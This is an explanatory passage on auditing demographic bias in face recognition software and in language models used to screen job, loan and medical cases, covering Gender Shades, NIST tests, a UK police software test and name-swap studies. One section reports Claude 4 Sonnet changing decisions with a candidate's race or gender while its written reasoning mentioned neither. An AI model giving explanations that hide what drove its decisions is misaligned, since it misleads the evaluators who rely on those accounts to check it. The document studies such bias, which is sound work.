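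Seven of the 27 image datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared are no longer available because their makers withdrew them, usually without stating a reason. Copies of withdrawn datasets often keep circulating. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of faces from the web, in 2019, yet two of the face-matching models that Xiang and colleagues tested had been trained on a cleaned-up copy of it. An evaluator who uses such a copy may be ignoring the objections that led to the withdrawal, but can't repeat earlier audits without it.

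FHIBE will change as well, because when a person withdraws, Sony replaces their pictures and tells users to delete the old version. This protects the people in the dataset, but nobody can then rerun an old audit on exactly the same images. Hutiri and Hoag also warn that clothing and surroundings will look dated in a decade or so. An evaluator should record which version of the dataset an audit used, and retest the older software on the new version before concluding that the newer software is fairer.

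## Testing face recognition against a reference dataset

In 2017, researchers who wanted to compare face software across skin tones had no suitable dataset. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked two common collections. People with lighter skin made up 80% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86% of Adience. Only about 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were women with darker skin.

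"Gender Shades" introduced its own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliaments post such portraits online under permissive licences, and these countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament. Typical skin tones in the African and Nordic countries are also near opposite ends of the human range.

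Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, because they considered it a more precise description of how a face looks. The two researchers and a third annotator rated each portrait on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a rating that was one type off would usually leave a face in the same group. They judged sex from names, titles and appearance.

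They used the benchmark to test three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. The share of people each product got wrong was:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

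A customer who saw only the bottom row would have had no reason to expect the results in the top row. All three companies soon released more accurate versions.

Image quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African members, whose portraits were similar in quality to the European ones and who had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and made no errors on the other groups. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 11%, but image quality is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

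*Gender Shades* tested products that guess a person's sex from a photo, although people often cite it as a test of face recognition. These products assign a single picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Recognition software turns each of two pictures into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Software that is bad at guessing sex could still be good at recognizing faces.

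### NIST's tests of recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first very large test of face recognition itself, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had racial labels. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

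False positive rates, which measure how often the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training pictures matter a great deal. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

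False negatives depended more on the quality of the photograph. In mugshots, which police take with standard lighting, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and make the software miss a match. False positive rates vary between groups even in excellent photographs, for instance because the training data included too few people from some groups.

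Grother and colleagues also criticised the common academic method of comparing groups' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate. This method in effect gives each group its own threshold, whereas nearly all real systems apply one threshold to everyone. It therefore hides the differences in false positives that people would experience.

A police search compares one face with everyone in a database, so even a tiny error rate matters. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the database holds *n* people, NIST gives the chance that a search for someone who is not there returns at least one wrong person as:

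1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly *n* × *f* when that number is small

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example of a database that holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database has an 18% chance of returning somebody else, compared with 0.8% for a man who is not in it, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

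The formula does not fit every product, because some adjust their scores to the database or avoid comparing the face with every entry. Grother and colleagues could not detect group differences in false positives for a few such search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. But other algorithms had higher false positive rates for African American women in NIST's tests on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019).

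NIST still tests new algorithms, and its explanation of the current results, updated in December 2025, shows large differences between them. In the test, NIST searches for about 650,000 people in a database of 350,000 travellers from four regions. Compared with the rate for East European women, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women and 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

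Those ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database. It held 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women, so the software had far more chances to mismatch an East Asian woman. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that group in the database cuts the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African one from 19 to about 50. The algorithm therefore seems about as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two West African women. This correction assumes that nearly all false matches are between people of the same group, which is roughly true here because the regions are far apart.

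Critics object that NIST's photographs are of much higher quality than those that police and shops use. NIST replies that false positive rates differ between groups even with good photographs, and that poor photographs may widen or narrow the differences, depending on the algorithm. It advises buyers to test the product they will use and to set its threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate.

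### A test of the software British police use

British police can search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the search software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the laboratory, which is the national measurement institute.

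The laboratory used a dataset that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product. It contains pictures of 401 people, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the under-18 Police Cadets, all of whom consented to this use. By their own description, 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 White, and 24 mixed or other. "Asian" here mainly means Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi, so the results for Asian people are not comparable with NIST's for East Asians.

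Each person posed for several kinds of picture, including custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies. The laboratory added one portrait of each person to about 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Because these groups were about the same size, unlike those in NIST's database, the software had a similar number of chances to mismatch someone from each group.

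The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose portrait it had left out. The first set measures how often the software finds the right person, and the second measures the false positive rate, which here means the share of searches that return at least one wrong person with a score above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which leaves almost no room for a gap between groups. But without a threshold it also returns a list of candidates when the person is not in the database, so every one of those searches is a false positive. Once the laboratory applied a threshold, gaps appeared:

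| Threshold | Correct matches: Asian | Correct matches: Black | Correct matches: White | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
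| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

An evaluator who tested only at 0.90 would report no false positives and conclude that the software's problem is failing to identify Black suspects. One who tested only at 0.80 would find almost equal rates of correct matches but a false positive rate roughly 140 times as high for Black people as for White people. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 widens the gap between the two false positive rates from about 5 percentage points to 39, but reduces the ratio between them to about 4. Whether the bias appears to grow or shrink therefore depends on whether the evaluator reports the difference or the ratio.

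The combined figures for Black people also obscure opposite problems for women and men. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, the software missed 17% of Black men and 10% of Black women, a difference just short of statistical significance.

### How much rests on one search

At the 0.80 threshold, the false positive rate for White people is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. When an average equals its standard error, usually a single person accounts for all of it. If the pictures were spread evenly, the 168 White people accounted for about 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one. The figure almost certainly comes from one false match of one White woman.

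With one event in 1,600 searches, the true White rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would make the Black rate about 16 times the White rate instead of 140 times. The gap is not in doubt, since the Black rate of 5.5% has a standard error of 1.5 points, but the ratio is too uncertain to report as a precise figure.

The estimate for Black women is more precise but still rough. The 60 Black women account for perhaps 590 searches. Nearly 60 of those searches were false positives, about half of all the false positives in the test. The standard error would be 1.2 points if the searches were independent, but the laboratory puts it at 2.6 points because many of the searches repeat the same women. The true rate could be from about 5% to 15%.

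The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons because it considered a correction unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction for the dozen or so main tests would lower the significance level from 0.05 to about 0.004. The racial gap in false positives would easily remain significant, but the gap in correct matches between White and Black people at 0.90 (*p* = 0.033) would not.

### Three tests of "equitable"

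The laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any of three conditions:

- Performance does not vary between groups, for instance because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold.
- It varies, but not by a statistically significant amount.
- It varies, but the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned.

At 0.90 the software meets the first condition for false positives. The test found no errors in about 590 searches for Black women, but the true error rate for them could still be 0.5%, or higher given how few women there were.

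The second condition is the weakest, because a small test makes it easier to meet. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women, or about seven searches, and zero for White people. The laboratory judged the variation too small to be statistically significant, but the same software might well have failed a larger test.

The third condition addresses the right question, but applying it requires a judgement about who is harmed. The laboratory argues that differences in accuracy don't affect the unknown person in the police's picture. The people at risk are those already in the database, whom a false match could turn into suspects. This is mostly right when the unknown person is a suspect, who benefits if the software misses them. But police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and a missed match could matter a lot to their families.

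### Whose pictures the police search for

Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the groups that police search for most often will tend to supply more of the false candidates. The laboratory estimated this effect by reweighting its searches at a threshold of 0.70, first giving every group an equal share and then matching each group's share of arrests in England and Wales:

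| | Share of arrests | False candidates if all groups are searched equally | False candidates if searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

Changing whose pictures police search for raises the share of White men among the false candidates from 4% to 29% and lowers the share of Black women from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concludes that whose pictures police search for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm.

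That is true of the totals, but it is a weak defence of the software. Black women make up 1% of arrests but 9% of the false candidates, while White men make up 69% of arrests but only 29% of the false candidates. At this threshold, a search for an absent Black woman produced a false positive 72% of the time, compared with 8% for a White man. A police force could change whom it searches for without removing this difference.

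The balanced database also limits what the test can predict. By NIST's formula, a real database with few Black women would produce fewer false matches for them, while one with many more photographs would produce more false matches for everybody. The test pictures were sharp and close up, unlike many stills from security cameras. The laboratory's results are therefore useful for comparing groups but poor at predicting error rates in police work. They also leave out the officers who check the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often bad at comparing unfamiliar faces.

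### The Idemia algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service, and the same laboratory tested it with a similar but not identical dataset and method. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm can reach high accuracy at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", but gives no error rates.

That sentence does not show that Idemia's algorithm is fairer than Cognitec's. Cognitec's software also has a setting, 0.85, at which the laboratory found no significant variation in false positives, and at that setting it still found 97% of the people in the database. The two products can't be compared at 0.80 either, because their thresholds are on different scales. A fair comparison would run both on the same pictures, set each threshold so that the software finds, say, 99% of the people in the database, and then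 compare false positives. Cognitec's software finds 99% at 0.80, where its false positive rate for Black women is 9.9%.

Other evidence favours Idemia. Its search algorithm was among the few with no detectable differences in false positives in NIST's 2019 tests. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm ranked in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives in NIST's current tests. The press release gives no figure, and a company's account of its own ranking is weak evidence. NIST publishes its results for each algorithm, so police can check the claim. They would also need to confirm that NIST tested the version they are buying.

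### Changing only the skin tone

None of these tests shows why the error rates differ. Portraits of Black women and white men differ in hairstyle, make-up and face shape as well as skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that the errors they found might come from facial shapes or styles that were correlated with darker skin and rare in the training data, rather than from darker skin itself.

One way to test whether skin tone itself causes errors is to change it and leave everything else in the photograph alone. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried this at IBM, whose product had done worst on darker-skinned women. They collected 1,204 similar photographic portraits of parliamentarians and digitally lightened the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women. This corrected IBM's classifier for only five or nine of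 them, depending on the method of lightening.

Of the 33 dark-skinned women the classifier misclassified, 29 had short hair, so Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether hair explained the errors. Classifiers given only the face, with the hair cropped out, also did worse on dark-skinned women. The researchers suspected that the cause was differences in lips, eyes and cheeks, together with make-up.

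Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used generated faces, which let them vary several features at once. They asked people to rate 5,000 faces from an image generator for skin tone, hair length, age and other features. They used the ratings to work out how to adjust the generator's inputs to change one feature while leaving the others mostly unchanged. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

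The generator didn't always produce the features the researchers wanted, so five people rated each feature of every new picture, and the researchers used those ratings as the correct labels. After they removed pictures of children, unrealistic faces and unclear cases, 5,335 pictures remained. They trained two classifiers to identify sex. On a copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on accuracy, while hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all affected it. In the parliamentary portraits, hardly any light-skinned women had short hair, so an effect of hair length could be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

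The generated faces also had flaws. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard as well. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The earrings might have helped the classifiers identify those women, hiding a real effect of skin tone. All four researchers worked for Amazon's cloud business, which sells face-analysis software, though the IBM team reached the same conclusion about skin tone using a different method. The two teams disagree about hair, but both may be right about their own classifiers. A classifier may rely on hair if the images include it, but otherwise it must rely on facial features that also differ between groups.

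### Two causal questions

Tests on the parliamentary portraits and on the generated faces produce different results partly because they measure different things. Testing on real people shows which groups a product fails on, while testing on altered faces shows whether changing one feature changes the result, as a matched-pair test of job applications does.

Suppose a product misclassifies every woman with short hair and no woman with long hair. In IBM's collection, 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women had short hair. A test on those portraits would find error rates of 72% and 46%, while a test that altered only skin tone would find no effect. Both results would be correct. Dark-skinned women would be misclassified more often, but the cause would be hair length, so the remedy would be to train the product on more short-haired women of every skin tone.

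A negligible effect of skin tone doesn't show that a product is free of racial bias, because people also perceive race from face shape and hairstyle. An evaluator who changed all three in a photograph would have a picture of a different person.

That problem is worse for recognition than for guessing sex. A recognition test needs two pictures that clearly show the same person, and it is hard to say whether a generated face with a different skin tone and nose is still the same person. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method to recognition would not be straightforward. For now, the main evidence on police searches comes from pictures of real people. Cognitec's engineers could choose better training pictures if they knew which features cause their software's errors, but a Black woman in the custody database faces the same risk of a false match whichever feature is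 responsible.

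## Building a test from matched applications and altered records

No reference dataset pairs applications for the warehouse supervisor's job with the right decisions, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the screening tool reacts to race has to make the test cases. The method comes from paired tests of human employers. Testers who interviewed in person always differed in more than race, and they knew the study's purpose. Written applications largely avoid both problems.

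### Two studies of human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They started from real résumés on job sites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. They usually sent four résumés to each employer, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

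Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names that people did not readily link to the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records.

Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with Black names. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names, so the gap was wider among stronger résumés.

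For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Because the researchers applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, they could also compare companies. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of those to be a false alarm.

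The gap varied little across the outside software vendors that companies used to run their hiring websites. Kline and colleagues took this as a sign that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies, but the result does not rule out a small bias shared by all the products.

### Adapting the method to software

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and assign the names at random so that differences between the résumés would average out. A screening tool usually scores each application separately, so an evaluator can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the scores.

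The evaluator first chooses the decision to test, which here is whether the tool sends an application to the recruiter at the threshold the company uses. Recording the score also helps, because a name can lower a score without changing the decision. The recruiter may need a separate test. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people showed little bias when they chose between job candidates on their own, but they mirrored the biases of a simulated AI system that gave them recommendations.

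Next, the evaluator collects or writes the base applications. Many should be borderline, because a tool that rejects everyone cannot show a gap. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, also include unqualified candidates, since a biased tool might promote a weak candidate as well as demote a strong one. They recommend that if a language model writes the résumés, a model from a different family should score them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style.

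Names are the usual signal of race, and the evaluator should use many for each group so that one odd name does not skew the result. The test works only if the software picks up the signal, which is easy to check when the software is a language model. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked each model to state the race and gender of their synthetic applicants. In most cases, the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

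A version with no name is also worth including. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A test that compared only the named versions would have missed this.

The rest of the application should stay the same, and nothing in it should contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues worked from real applications, so they removed mentions of the applicant's ethnic background, spouse and children, and replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities.

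The evaluator then assigns names to applications at random, or gives every application the same mix of names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe how this went wrong in part of their test. After they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

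The order of candidates needs the same care whenever a model compares them side by side. According to *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose a woman over a man 54.8% of the time, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time.

Finally, the evaluator repeats some submissions unchanged. Language models can give different answers to identical text, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the effect of a name has to be distinguishable from this variation. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in their data to test their analysis, which measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10.

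### From matched pairs to a result

Suppose the evaluator writes 40 base applications for the warehouse job and submits each one under ten pairs of names, one Black and one white in each pair. That makes 400 pairs, with these results:

| | Black-named version passed | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version passed | 174 | 26 |
| White-named version rejected | 12 | 188 |

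The tool passed 200 of the white-named applications (50%) and 186 of the Black-named ones (46.5%), a gap of 3.5 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.93, so the tool easily meets the four-fifths rule. The gap is still unacceptable if the name alone caused it.

In 362 of the pairs, both versions got the same decision. Only the other 38, the *discordant pairs*, carry information about the gap. If names had no effect, about half of the 38 would favour each group. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split departs from that. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version passed, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named version did:

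χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here it is 13² / 38, or about 4.4. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the gap, with *n* pairs in total, is:

√[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ] / *n*

This is 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 6.5 points. The ordinary two-proportion test would treat the 800 applications as unrelated and give a *z* of only 1.0. Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak applications, which would otherwise hide the effect of the name.

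But the 400 pairs come from only 40 applications. If results for the same application have a correlation of even 0.1, the 400 pairs provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval then widens to between −0.6 and 7.6 points, and the result is no longer statistically significant. The evaluator should write more base applications before accusing anybody, since adding names to the same 40 would help much less.

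The same arithmetic applies to the 2.12-point gap that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found for GPT-3.5-turbo. In 953 of the 24,024 pairs, only the white-named candidate got a callback, and in 443, only the Black-named candidate did. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, and the formula gives an interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The researchers used four pairs for each job posting, but an interval that allows for this is the same.

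### Language models as recruiters

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran one of the best-known early tests. They used three models that turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how similar the lists are. According to the University of Washington's summary, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, each covering one model and one occupation, so they measure how consistent the bias was but not how large.

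Gaebler and colleagues found differences in the opposite direction. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked eight language models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a later version of the study covered 11 models, and that the gaps were often just a few percentage points.

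An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They did not use matched pairs. Each résumé had a random mix of work experience, education and skills, and in so large a sample the differences between groups average out. Compared with white men, the scores were:

| | Difference in score | Difference in the chance of scoring 80 or more |
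|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Even an average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 could push some résumés below the threshold, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. The difference could mean that about 6 résumés in every 100 dropped by five points. The table also shows why race and gender need testing together. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men.

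The published version of the study added four models. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most penalised Black men. An and colleagues estimated the resulting differences in the chance of being hired at about 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Bias that appears with realistic detail

A model that passes a simple test can fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with changed names and instructed them not to discriminate. In the simple test, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in favour of Black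 candidates when the company was Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers instructed them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Meta's page contained phrases about people "from all backgrounds", which might have explained the direction of the bias, but deleting these phrases left the gap about as large.

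None of this was evident from the models' written reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it mentioned neither in its explanations, so an evaluator who read only those would have found nothing wrong.

### Dialect as a signal

Dialect, like a name, can signal race in an application. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a test of dialect bias in *Nature* in 2024. They gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked for judgements about the writer without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard English.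 In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 28% of speakers of African American English and 23% of speakers of standard English.

When the prompt named the race instead, the models' descriptions of Black people were much more positive. Training models on human feedback had improved what they wrote about Black people without removing the prejudice against the dialect. This matters for tools that read cover letters or interview transcripts, because a test that changes only the name cannot detect that prejudice.

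### Altering real records for loans and medical care

When decisions are based on forms rather than prose, an evaluator can take real records, change the race and resubmit them. Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues did this in 2024 with American mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. But underwriting software does not normally receive the applicant's race, so the result shows how a model's decisions might change if it received or inferred that information.

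*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies the same idea to single decisions. The method changes race and its listed proxies to the values of the favoured group, scores the record again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Whether it changes depends heavily on how far the original score was from the threshold. An applicant far below the threshold may have lost many points because of race and would still fail without that loss, while a small loss can decide the outcome for someone near it. The share of a score that came from protected traits ignores this distance, and it was worse than chance at identifying the decisions that changed. The method misses any proxy that the evaluator has not listed.

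In medicine, the favourable outcome is harder to identify. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions, 31 with different social or demographic labels and one with none. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Extra attention may help a patient whom doctors would otherwise neglect, but an unnecessary procedure harms the patient. An evaluator therefore needs a clinician to judge the right treatment for each case, as well as a comparison between versions.

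Studies of this kind are hard to combine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 24 studies published between 2021 and 2024 and summarised them in words because their designs differed too much to pool the results.

### Results for current models

Most tests of newer models have found either no racial gap or a small one in favour of Black candidates. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* covers, nine significantly favoured Black-named candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. The largest gap came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while a much larger Llama model had almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap.

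Vohra and Ravikiran tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 existing public profiles for each kind of decision and put 40 different names on each profile. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons of race or gender was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

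The ratings may still slightly favor Black-named applicants. They scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones in hiring, on a five-point scale, and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both confidence intervals just exclude zero before the correction. In triage the difference was 0.003. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in the rankings, at least as much as any effect of race or gender.

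These are good results for the current models, but they apply to bare models with short prompts. The test included none of the company details that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and neither study tested a finished hiring product.

### Why the direction differs

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that models have changed. A language model first learns from a huge body of text that contains plenty of prejudice, and its developer then trains it to behave well. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggest that this second stage produced the tilt towards women and minorities. Developers may have overcorrected. The contrast Hofmann and colleagues found fits this account, since the second stage could teach a model to be careful about stated race without changing how it reacts to dialect.

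But the age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because studies of GPT-3.5 versions have produced conflicting results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favoured white candidates, Gaebler and colleagues that it favoured minorities, and An and colleagues that it favoured women and penalised Black men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also includes only one model from before 2024, which is weak evidence for a reversal between generations.

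The studies test models on different tasks. In one, the model answers "yes" or "no" about a short profile. In another, it rates a long application with an interview transcript, and in a third, it gives a score out of 100. Wilson and Caliskan's models did not answer questions. The studies also use different names and jobs. The wording of an advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models playing Black job seekers expressed the least interest of any racial group in jobs whose advertisements used subtly excluding language.

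Martin Lukk proposed in 2026 that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement. In his test of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage, though their test could have missed a small ranking penalty in lending or triage. Because nobody can yet predict the direction of bias from the design alone, an evaluator has to test the model, prompt and type of application that the company uses.

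### Names also signal class

A distinctively Black name may suggest a poor background as well as race, so an employer or a model might be reacting to class. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find how educated the mothers of children with each name were. Applicants with names from less educated families did not get noticeably fewer callbacks. A better address also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, whereas we would expect it to help them more if employers had marked them down for seeming poor.

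These checks help, but a mother's education is a crude measure of what a name suggests. Choosing names that suggest a higher class doesn't fully solve this either. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is one that highly educated Black mothers choose. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their names have the same problem.

When the decision system is software, the evaluator can sometimes examine its internal workings. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of texts to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in each open model. They then held that activity at the midpoint between the two groups while the model screened résumés. The racial gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting. The adjustment also reduced a gap between candidates who listed historically Black colleges and those who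 listed mostly white ones. This suggests that the models were responding to something close to race, although their internal representation of race may include associations with class.

It may matter little to an applicant called Lakisha whether the tool marks her down because her name sounds Black or because it sounds poor. The second penalty is just as irrelevant to the job, and it still falls mostly on Black applicants.

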